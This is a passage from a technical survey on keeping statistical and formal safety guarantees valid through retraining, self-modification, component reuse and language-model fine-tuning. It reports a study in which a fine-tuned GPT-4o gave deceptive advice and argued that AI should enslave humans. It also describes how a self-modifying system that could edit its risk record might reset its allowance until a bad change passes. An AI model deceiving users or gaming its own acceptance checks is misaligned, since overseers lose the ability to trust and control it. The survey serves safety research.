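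Another experiment used the entrance exams of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether their university grades would average above 3.0. The researchers tried five definitions of fairness between men and women, allowed a failure rate of 5%, and ran 250 trials. The Seldonian algorithm met the chosen definition in every trial. Two existing algorithms designed for fairness each violated at least one of the five definitions.

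With no failures in 250 trials, the true failure rate is at most 1.2% at 95% confidence. That is well below the 5% allowed, so the safety test was probably stricter than necessary.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models trained on people's judgements of their answers. The method trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses a t-test to check for unsafe behaviour on the other, so its guarantee is approximate too.

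### The cost of repeated updates

The simplest safety test, like the one with 300 samples in the first section, accepts a network only if it has no failures on n independent inputs. A network that fails on a share p of inputs passes this test with probability (1 − p)^n, so supporting a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence requires at least 299 inputs.

Now suppose the operator retrains 20 times and runs 299 fresh tests each time. If every new version failed on just over 1% of inputs, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The operator can keep the total risk at 5% by dividing it equally, which allows 0.25% for each update (a Bonferroni correction). Each update then needs 597 tests, or 11,940 in total. Doubling the tests makes the risk for each update 20 times smaller because the chance of passing by luck shrinks exponentially.

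Good networks also fail the longer test more often. A network that fails on 0.1% of inputs, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing on at least one of 299 inputs and a 45% chance of failing on at least one of 597. A test that tolerates a few failures would reject fewer good networks, but it would need more inputs to support the same claim.

An operator who doesn't know how many updates will follow can't divide the risk equally among them. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) allows the k-th attempt a risk of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these amounts never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. With δ = 5%, the first update needs 368 failure-free tests, the twentieth 900 and the hundredth 1,216.

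The operator must also decide what to compare each update with. If each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before it, 20 updates that each lose half a percentage point of accuracy lose ten points in total. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines this problem under the name "bio-creep". Comparing every version with the original as well would limit the total loss.

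### Using the same test set again

Fresh tests are expensive if, for example, doctors have to label every case. Developers are therefore tempted to test each update on the same data, which gradually turns the test set into training data. Suppose a network fails on 10% of inputs, including 100 of the 1,000 in the test set, and its developer retrains it until it handles those 100 correctly. The next version passes all 1,000 tests, but it may still fail on almost 10% of other inputs. The calculation above no longer applies, because it assumed that nobody had used the test inputs to choose the weights.

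This can happen without intent to cheat. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that a developer may fit the model to accidental patterns in the test data without noticing.

Adaptive data analysis studies how to draw valid conclusions when earlier results from the same data influence later questions. It mainly does this by limiting what the developer learns from each test. Some methods round the results to a coarse grid, and others add random noise. The guarantees for both usually apply only to enormous datasets. Feng and colleagues want methods that work with the smaller datasets common in medicine, so theirs reveal only whether an update passed.

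With so little information, the developer's possible choices can be counted. There is one possible first update. The second can depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possibilities for it, then four for the third. For T updates this gives 2^T − 1 possible tests, or 1,048,575 for 20 updates. The 5% risk has to be divided by that number, but each halving of the risk takes only 69 more failure-free inputs, so a shared set of 1,678 inputs is enough for all 20 updates.

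| Method for 20 updates | Inputs in each test | Inputs in total | Largest total risk | Chance that a network with a 0.1% failure rate passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs, 5% risk each | 299 | 5,980 | 64% | 74% |
| Fresh inputs, 5% risk in total | 597 | 11,940 | 5% | 55% |
| One shared set, only pass or fail revealed | 1,678 | 1,678 | 5% | 19% |

The shared set needs about a seventh as many inputs as fresh sets with the same total risk, but good networks usually fail the test. The developer can't look at the failures to find out what went wrong. Successive versions also tend to make the same mistakes, so one difficult input could block the whole series.

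Feng and colleagues consider the equal division too cautious, partly because successive versions are so similar. Their methods account for this similarity and, when an update passes, give its share of the 5% to later tests. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did while still controlling the rate of wrong approvals.

### When the tests no longer match the inputs in use

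All of these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive. The retrained example network showed why this assumption matters, since it would pass any number of tests drawn from its new training data.

Distributions also drift after release. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) shows that if the distribution moves by at most V each period, on a suitable measure of distance, the expected loss of any proposed update rises by at most V each period. If V is 0.2 percentage points and the tests supported a failure rate of 1%, the same network could fail on 5% of inputs after 20 periods. The bound is useful only if there is good reason to believe a value for V, and a sudden change, such as a new sensor, could exceed any value estimated from past drift.

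Retraining a controller can also change the inputs it receives. For example, a rover that takes different routes meets different obstacles. Data recorded under the old controller then come from the wrong distribution. The standard algorithm in the diabetes experiment dealt with this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded days that are more likely under the new treatment than under the old one.

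### The case for statistical guarantees

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees because certainty is out of reach. A car in city traffic encounters situations that nobody listed in advance, and verification tools can't handle networks with millions of units. Failures are so easy to find in trained networks that a perfect network seems unlikely. Some error would remain even after ideal training, because people sometimes disagree about the correct label.

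In one proposed approach, engineers first analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to learn which errors of the trained component matter. Misclassifying an object may be harmless if the vehicle would have done the same thing with the correct classification. They then analyse the trained component in detail and work out what its error bounds imply for the system's requirements.

How to combine the bounds depends on whether components fail together. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, they both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases. If fog causes all the failures of both, they both miss 1% of pedestrians. Bensalem and colleagues therefore accept one overall error rate for a component only when its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise they want a bound for each input.

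For the component itself, Bensalem and colleagues suggest a monitor that groups recorded inputs, or the network's internal representations of them, into boxes, separating cases the network handled well from cases it handled badly. When a new input falls into a box of well-handled cases, the system accepts the network's decision. The recorded cases in a box support a bound on the error rate there, and a second bound covers how often future inputs will fall into any box. They leave combining the two bounds to future work, so their approach doesn't yet produce a figure for a real system.

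Their case against certainty is convincing for a whole vehicle in traffic. It is weaker for a narrower claim, such as y ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1, which doesn't depend on what happens on the road. Retraining also changes the internal representations, so the operator would have to rebuild any of the monitor's boxes that use those representations and collect new evidence for the bounds.

### A proof before every change

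The methods so far keep the training procedure fixed, but some systems can rewrite that as well. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes an extreme version, a program that can change any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. Before making a change, the program must prove that the change is more useful than continuing to search for a better one. It measures usefulness by its current goal, so it can't switch to an easier goal unless the switch serves the current one.

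Schmidhuber argues that one such proof covers all later changes that the current change affects, because the proof has to take them into account. If no proof exists either way, the machine does not make the change, even if it would have helped.

Wu and colleagues think the main practical difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof for a complex learning system. The proofs in earlier sections concerned a few outputs of a small network, whereas a Gödel machine would have to prove that new weights lead to better results over its whole future.

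### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

There is also a logical difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system.

1. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will meet. It needs a general statement: whenever T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
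2. For a particular action, let X be the claim "this action is safe". The agent must prove in T that "if T proves X, then X is true".
3. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states Löb's theorem for any system at least as powerful as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X.
4. If the agent could prove the general statement, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.
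5. So either T proves false things, or the agent can't prove the general statement and can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then X is true." Suppose T proves L. T can also prove that it has proved L, and together these give X. So if T proves L, then T proves X. By assumption, if T proves X, then X is true, so if T proves L, then X is true. This is L, so T has now proved L, and X follows.

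*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this to a machine that considers editing its source code. The machine tries to establish that everything it proves after the change will be true, but it can't establish this even for its current reasoning.

The obstacle doesn't affect the checks described in earlier sections. A tool that verifies a retrained network proves a claim about particular weights, which doesn't require assuming that the network's reasoning is sound or proving that the tool's own reasoning is.

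### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a suitable weaker one is sound. But each successor would have to be weaker than the last, and eventually they could prove nothing useful. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two constructions that avoid this. Each gives an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. To use these constructions, a machine that edits itself may have to leave some parts of its code unmodified.

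One can also change the logic. Löb's theorem applies to any logic that allows self-referring sentences and follows a few ordinary rules, such as the rule that if the system can prove a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief follow these rules and become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. It proposes two replacements that the theorem does not apply to and that still give a plausible account of what a rational agent knows and believes.

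*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof is worth the effort, because an agent that proves something about its environment must start from arbitrary assumptions about how probable different environments are. Its proofs about the environment are therefore no more reliable than statistical estimates. This objection applies to a Gödel machine, whose proofs must predict the effects of its actions. It does not apply to proofs in pure mathematics or to a proof of what given weights compute.

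### Self-modifying agents that use tests

Recent self-modifying systems mostly replace the proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrites its own code and uses measured performance to guide the search. However, a change can score higher by chance, so a system that keeps every higher-scoring change may keep some that are no better.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested agents that edited the prompts, memory, tools and workflows around a language model whose weights stayed fixed. Across two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models, 45.59% of the changes accepted for a higher score made the agent worse. Their statistical gate, TRUST, reduced this share to 2.78%. The largest drop in performance during a run averaged 0.05 percentage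 points with TRUST, compared with 4.96 when any change that raised the score was accepted. TRUST also gave a higher final score than the other statistical gates they tried.

The gate works like a series of bets, one per task, that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the current one. The stake starts at 1. If the new version is in fact unacceptably worse, the bets don't gain on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The gate can therefore accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20, without fixing the number of tests in advance.

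TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably worse. With a limit of 10%, an agent that accepts 20 changes could accept two bad ones on average. TRUST also reuses test tasks, which can inflate the scores. The operator chooses how much to correct for this, and the guarantee holds only if the inflation is no larger than the correction.

Wu and colleagues limit the probability of accepting even one change that isn't an improvement. They tested this on a program that chose settings for a numerical method, with 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. A rule that accepted whatever looked better on eight samples wrongly accepted at least one change in 76.5% of the runs. Their method never did, and it raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed almost nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test of each change also made no errors and needed slightly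 fewer evaluations than theirs.

In artificial settings with more noise, the limit on total risk reduced wrong acceptances to at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the plain test. But almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. It also rejected useful changes more often, so final performance was lower. The limit seems worth using only where a single bad update would do serious harm.

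They also tried the method on an image classifier that was still learning. The method accepted the first proposed update, which gained 11.9 percentage points on the test images. It rejected the second, which had gained 0.4 points on development images but lost 0.016 on the test images. Each test took about half a minute, while training and development took about four hours, so testing can add little time when labelled data are plentiful.

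Wu and colleagues show that if both the total risk and the evidence in each test are limited, the expected number of changes a system accepts is finite. Their schedule leaves less risk for each new attempt, so the tests must keep growing, as they did above from 368 inputs to 1,216. The guarantee also covers an average score, so a change could raise the average and still cause a rare disaster unless the operator tests for that separately.

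Like the constructions that avoid Löb's theorem by restricting self-editing, the method does not let the system change the evaluator, the access to test data, the acceptance rule or the record of how much risk it has used. If the system could edit that record, it could reset its risk allowance to 5% after every failed attempt and keep trying until a bad change passed.

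## Moving an unchanged component to a new setting

A component can lose its guarantee even if its weights don't change. As explained in the first section, the example network exceeds its limit in a machine whose sensor reads up to 2 or whose motor tolerates only 0.7. For x > 0.5, the original weights give y = 0.4x + 0.4, so y ≤ 1 holds only up to x = 1.5.

An engineer who stored only "y ≤ 1 for x between 0 and 1" would have to analyse the network again for each machine. A slightly more general record would avoid this: if the readings stay between 0 and u, where u is at least 0.5, the output never exceeds 0.4u + 0.4. A sensor that reads up to 2 then needs a motor that tolerates 1.2, and a motor limited to 0.7 needs readings no higher than 0.75. However, the assumptions behind a result are easy to lose, and a rocket was once destroyed because this happened.

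### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4. This was not learned software, but any reused component can fail in the same way.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over from the other. One routine aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had needed the routine to keep running so that its crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they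 didn't want to change software that worked.

The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The developers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload under 80% and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The value stayed within the limit on Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

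About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut itself down as its specification required. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later and began sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket. The backup unit didn't help, because both units ran the same program on the same trajectory.

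A test could have caught the error. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with a software model, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, simulations with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

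The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment. It also thought that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its operating limits.

Trained components need such a declaration even more. The Ariane software at least detected an error, although the response was disastrous. The example network would output 1.2 for a reading of 2 without raising any error.

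### Assume-guarantee contracts

A contract is a standard way to write down such limits. It consists of an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, a run of the system satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G, meaning that either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

Someone who wants to reuse the component has to check two implications:

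E ⇒ A and G ⇒ R

Here E is what the new setting ensures about the component's inputs, and R is what the new system needs from its outputs. For the example network, A could be "x lies between 0 and 1" and G could be "y ≤ 0.8", the maximum that branch and bound found. A machine whose sensor reads up to 0.9 and whose motor tolerates up to 0.85 passes both checks. A sensor that reads up to 2 fails E ⇒ A, and a motor limited to 0.7 fails G ⇒ R. Neither check uses the network's weights, so a supplier could keep them secret.

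The combination can be safe even if the check fails. With a sensor that reads up to 1.2, E ⇒ A fails, but the highest output would be only 0.88. The supplier could prove a wider contract, or the buyer could add a guard that replaces any reading above 1 with 1.

Under this definition, a run satisfies the contract whenever the assumption fails, whatever the component does. In this sense, Ariane 5's inertial units satisfied any contract that assumed an Ariane 4 trajectory. The same problem affects the probability that *ScenicProver* assigns to a contract, which is the share of runs that satisfy it. Suppose the assumption holds in 40% of runs in the new setting, and the guarantee fails in 5% of those. Then 98% of runs satisfy the contract, although the component may misbehave in all of the 60% where the assumption fails. The buyer therefore needs to know how often the assumption holds.

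### Parts for a vehicle nobody has designed yet

Suppliers in the car industry often develop a part before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes safety requirements and a design for the rest of the vehicle, then develops the part to fit them. The company that builds the part into a vehicle must establish that these assumptions are valid for that vehicle. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* describes a safety manual that connects the two steps by listing the constraints on using the part and the work needed to integrate it. Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has a chapter on such elements, with examples for a system, a hardware component and a software component, but Part 10 gives guidance rather than requirements.

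In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues found that the previous edition gave no guidance on how to capture and check the assumptions. They propose writing the assumptions as contracts. Strong contracts must hold in every machine that uses the part, while weak contracts may hold in only some. Each contract comes with its evidence, such as test results, so an engineer can see which evidence still applies in a particular machine.

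They demonstrate this on software that moves a wheel loader's arm to a stored position. They reuse the software in a very large loader for closed construction sites and a small one that often works in public places.

One strong contract concerns a timer that switches the function off if lifting takes too long, which can be a sign of a hydraulic leak. The timer must be set between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's normal lifting time under full load. The large loader needs about 10 seconds to raise its arm, so its timer must be between 10 and 12 seconds. The small loader is twice as fast, so its timer must be between 5 and 6 seconds. If someone copied the large loader's setting to the small one, the arm could take twice as long as it should before the timer switched the function off.

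A weak contract concerns accuracy. It guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the stored position, and the allowance comes from four sources:

| Source of error | Allowance in radians |
|---|---|
| Angle sensor | 0.02 |
| Movement of the arm | 0.01 |
| Stored position | 0 |
| The software's own command | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.04 |

The small loader has a better angle sensor and an error-detecting code that protects the stored position, so the contract holds. It fails in the large loader because the arm's movement doesn't meet the assumed accuracy. But the large loader's work doesn't require high precision and takes place in a controlled environment, so Šljivo and colleagues drop accuracy from its safety requirements. The large loader can therefore use the same software without the guarantee.

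### Contracts for cameras

The loader's contracts are easy to write because angles and times are numbers with limits. For a component that receives camera images, the assumption might be "the input is an image of a road", and nobody has a formula for that. Setting an interval for each pixel doesn't work because the same road looks different in almost every pixel at noon and at midnight, and intervals wide enough for both would also admit random noise and photographs of nearly anything.

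The guarantee is just as difficult to specify. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that engineers can state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" completely, but the standard assumes that they can also specify the component's behaviour in full. For perception, this may be impossible in principle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the conclusion in the literature that there is no full specification apart from the training set, so testing is generally incomplete. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries, lists "specifiability" among the seven main challenges for certifying machine learning.

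Partial specifications do exist. For example, pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall, so the system can discard any detection of a taller one. That removes some false alarms but doesn't help with the pedestrians the system misses.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a related gap between safety requirements for a whole automated vehicle and evidence about the performance of its perception component. The paper provides a template for the argument that connects the two.

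Perception contracts make that connection without describing images, by limiting the difference between a vehicle's true state and the component's estimate of it. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side when it is centred. If the controller keeps the estimated distance from the centre below 0.4 metres, the car stays in its lane as long as the contract holds the estimate's error to at most 0.45 metres.

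*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system this way, with the controller and the vehicle's dynamics on the conventional side and the camera and perception network on the other. Established verification tools can handle the conventional side. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of contract. One is the weakest sufficient assumption, which engineers can derive from the conventional side alone, so it doesn't depend on any particular perception component. The other is a perception contract in the narrower sense, which also has to match the component in use. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

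This division makes reuse easier to reason about. If the car moves to a city with the same lane width, the proof about steering still applies, and new evidence is needed only to show that the perception network's error stays within 0.45 metres. If the same network goes into a truck 2.5 metres wide with an equally precise controller, the space on each side shrinks to 0.5 metres, and the network's error must stay within 0.1 metres. A network with a maximum error of 0.3 metres would meet the car's limit but not the truck's.

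Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, note that the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. They also warn that moving a model to different hardware can change its accuracy, even if its weights stay the same, because the hardware may represent numbers differently.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Evidence for a limit such as 0.45 metres comes from images recorded in particular places. Ashmore and colleagues list reasons why later inputs may differ. People may use the system more widely than its developers intended, a sensor may fail, an attacker may manipulate the inputs, or the world may change, sometimes because people react to the model.

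A statistical guarantee can survive a limited shift in a weaker form. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new settings assign to any set of inputs, a measure known as total variation distance. The inputs on which the component fails are one such set, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian detector in one city and wants to use it in a foggier one.

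| Weather | Share of images, old city | Share of images, new city | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Rain | 9% | 20% | 3% |
| Fog | 1% | 10% | 28% |

The overall failure rate in the old city is 1%. If only the weather differs between the cities, 20% of the probability moves from clear weather to rain and fog, so d is 0.2 and the formula gives an upper limit of 21% on the new failure rate. A tighter limit is 10%, ten times the old rate, because no kind of weather is more than ten times as common in the new city as in the old one. If the developer has separate failure rates for each kind of weather, they can calculate the new rate directly, and it is 3.75%. Recording test results by condition is therefore more useful for later reuse than recording only an average.

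All three figures depend on fog looking the same in both cities. If 5% of the new city's images show snow, and the developer never tested the detector on snow, the only safe assumption is that it fails on all of those images.

It's also hard to measure d for images. Two collections of photographs will almost never share an image, so a direct comparison would put d at its maximum of 1 even if both collections came from the same street. Developers have to compare summaries such as the weather, which may leave out the difference that matters. Ashmore and colleagues consider defining a meaningful measure of similarity for such data an open problem, along with detecting a shift in time.

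A proof that covers every input in a range is much less sensitive to a change of setting. The example network satisfies y ≤ 1 for every reading up to 1.5, however often each reading occurs. If 2% of readings in a new machine exceed 1.5, at most 2% of commands can break the limit, and the operator can measure the share of readings above 1.5 with a simple counter.

### Checking whether the old model covers the new place

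In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) weaken the guarantee according to how likely its assumptions are to hold in the new environment. They observe that no one had studied how existing perception contracts or related models behave when the distribution of images changes.

Their method has three steps.

1. They divide the system's states into cells and use recorded runs to estimate how often the perception network reports each cell. Each probability gets a range instead of a single value, which produces a model called an interval Markov decision process. The ranges contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence.
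2. A verification tool finds the worst case within those ranges and computes a bound β on the probability that a run violates the property.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its true values also lie within the ranges.

With confidence 1 − γ, a run in the new environment has the property with probability at least 1 − β.

Suppose the old data put the network's chance of reporting the correct cell between 90% and 96%, and β is 5%. In the new environment, the network is correct in 186 of 200 cases. If all values seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true value lies in that range is about 89%. Multiplying this by 95% gives a probability of about 85% that a run has the property. If the network were correct in only 170 cases, the probability that the range still applies would fall to about 1%, leaving almost no guarantee.

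A real model contains many such ranges, and the new environment has to fit all of them. If there are 20 independent ranges and each has an 89% chance of applying, the chance that all of them apply is only about 10%. Collecting more data in the new environment helps if that environment resembles the old one. Wider ranges also make a fit more likely, but they include worse cases, so β rises.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial route-following task and on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth between two hills to reach the top. A trained network estimated the car's position from images, and a second network chose its actions. The method reliably distinguished environments that resembled the training data from those that had shifted. Both tasks are far simpler than driving in traffic, where the number of cells and ranges would be much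 larger.

### Reusing the early layers

Developers often reuse only part of a network. In transfer learning, they keep the early layers of a trained image network, which detect general features such as edges or eyes, and train new final layers for another task. The early layers are then an unchanged component in a new setting. Developers would like to carry over properties such as robustness to small, deliberately chosen changes to an image (adversarial robustness).

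Part of a robustness proof can carry over when a developer keeps a network's early layers and trains a new final layer. Suppose the early layers turn an image into a list of numbers, and someone has proved that no permitted change to the image moves this list by a distance of more than 0.1. The new final layer scores each label by multiplying the list by that label's weights. If the weights for two labels differ by a vector of length 3, the gap between their scores can shrink by at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so an image whose correct label leads by 0.5 keeps that label. If training produces a difference of length 8, the gap could shrink by 0.8, and the proof no longer guarantees the label. The developer therefore has to limit the new weights as well as keep the old ones.

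The figure of 0.1 must also hold for the new images. Pham and Sun's proof, for example, covers images close to 25 handwritten digits, so it wouldn't cover photographs of faces.

A developer without such a proof can test the new network by attacking it and checking whether its labels change, but a network that passes may still fail against a stronger attack.

Ashmore and colleagues caution that a reused model may also bring failures from its old task into the new one, and that checking existing models for faults is an unsolved problem. They accept that evidence about a model may be reusable with it, provided the assumptions behind the evidence also hold in the new domain. The new user can check this only if the original developer recorded those assumptions. In *Verification of the learned model*, a guide for practitioners, the same three researchers therefore ask developers to state the limits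 and assumptions of each verification result clearly enough for potential users to judge whether the model suits their application.

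## What fine-tuning does to the safety behaviour of language models

A developer who fine-tunes a language model puts someone else's component to a new use and changes its weights. The original maker has usually trained and tested the model's safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with fraud. Nobody has verified that behaviour, so there is no proof for fine-tuning to invalidate, but the old test results may no longer describe the new model.

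Researchers typically test a model by sending it a few hundred harmful requests and using a second model, the judge, to classify whether each reply gives real help. They report the share of replies that do, called the harmfulness rate or the attack success rate. This rate is weaker than a statistical guarantee because researchers pick the requests to cover many topics instead of sampling them from what users ask. It is mainly useful for comparing models on the same requests with the same judge.

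People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, but damage from well-meant fine-tuning is easier to miss because nobody is looking for it.

### Harmless data, less safe models

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on public datasets of everyday instructions and helpful answers, and used GPT-4 to judge the safety of the models' responses.

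| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.

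Safety fell in all five cases, and refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently fell more than refusals on other subjects. Larger weight changes at each training step and smaller batches of examples generally reduced safety further.

As with the example network, the training loss gives no warning of this, because the new data contain no harmful requests.

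### Different scores from the same procedure

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly for five epochs (passes through the data). They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which are arbitrary numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

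Both models fulfilled substantially more of the requests after fine-tuning on either dataset. How many more depended on the random seed, a setting that most developers would never think about. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

Part of the variation came from the test itself. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give a different result when someone repeats the test. In one example, a fine-tuned Llama model refused to write insults about foreign students, then wrote them when given the same request again.

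A test result, like a proof, therefore applies to only one set of weights. Repeating the same fine-tuning with the same data produces a new model that needs its own test. If researchers compare two methods using a single run of each, a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

Fraser and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the training procedure. They had the Llama model answer the training questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it fell after the first epoch. The procedure alone did little damage, so most of the loss of safety must have come from the content or style of the original answers.

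Fraser and colleagues also got a different result for GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service. It became safer on the same benchmark. They infer that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model is used, and the service's log did show a safety evaluation. Such safeguards are good for customers, but they hide the effect of fine-tuning alone.

### Image generators that keep their quality

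Text-to-image models can lose safety behaviour in the same way, and the usual quality checks may not reveal it. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared 11 methods for stopping Stable Diffusion v1.5 from producing nudity, violence and similar content. They fine-tuned all the weights of each protected model on harmless captioned photographs, then tested it again with harmful prompts.

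Image quality improved in all 11 models, and the match between image and prompt improved or stayed the same. For the model protected by AdvUnlearn, the standard measure of distance from real photographs improved, falling by 57 points. Yet that model scored only 0.159 for keeping its safety, one of the two lowest scores. Someone who checked only image quality and prompt match would have judged the fine-tuning a success. Models protected by two other methods, UCE and RECE, scored much higher on safety, at 0.942 and 0.980.

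These scores are difficult to translate into numbers of harmful images. Alam and colleagues define the score as

1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. No change gives 0.5, so by this formula only four of the 11 models became less safe and the other seven became safer. But the formula doesn't fit all the published scores. The model protected by a method called SalUn started with a harmfulness of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, and its score of 0.726 would require a drop of almost a full point. The scores are probably usable as a ranking, but not as a measure of how much safety each model lost.

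The ranking also depends on the data. The method ESD scored 0.684 after fine-tuning on English captions, but averaged 0.291 after fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. When Alam and colleagues tested the English version with prompts designed to get round safeguards, ESD's score fell to 0.020 and UCE's to 0.384. A developer can't assume that a method that still worked after one round of fine-tuning will work after the next, or against other prompts.

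### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model's answers to questions unrelated to code included malicious advice, deception and arguments that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. The effect did not appear when the same data included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a lesson on security.

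*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is a longer account, published in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The effect also occurred in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It remains unclear how the effect spreads from one task to another, according to the summary.

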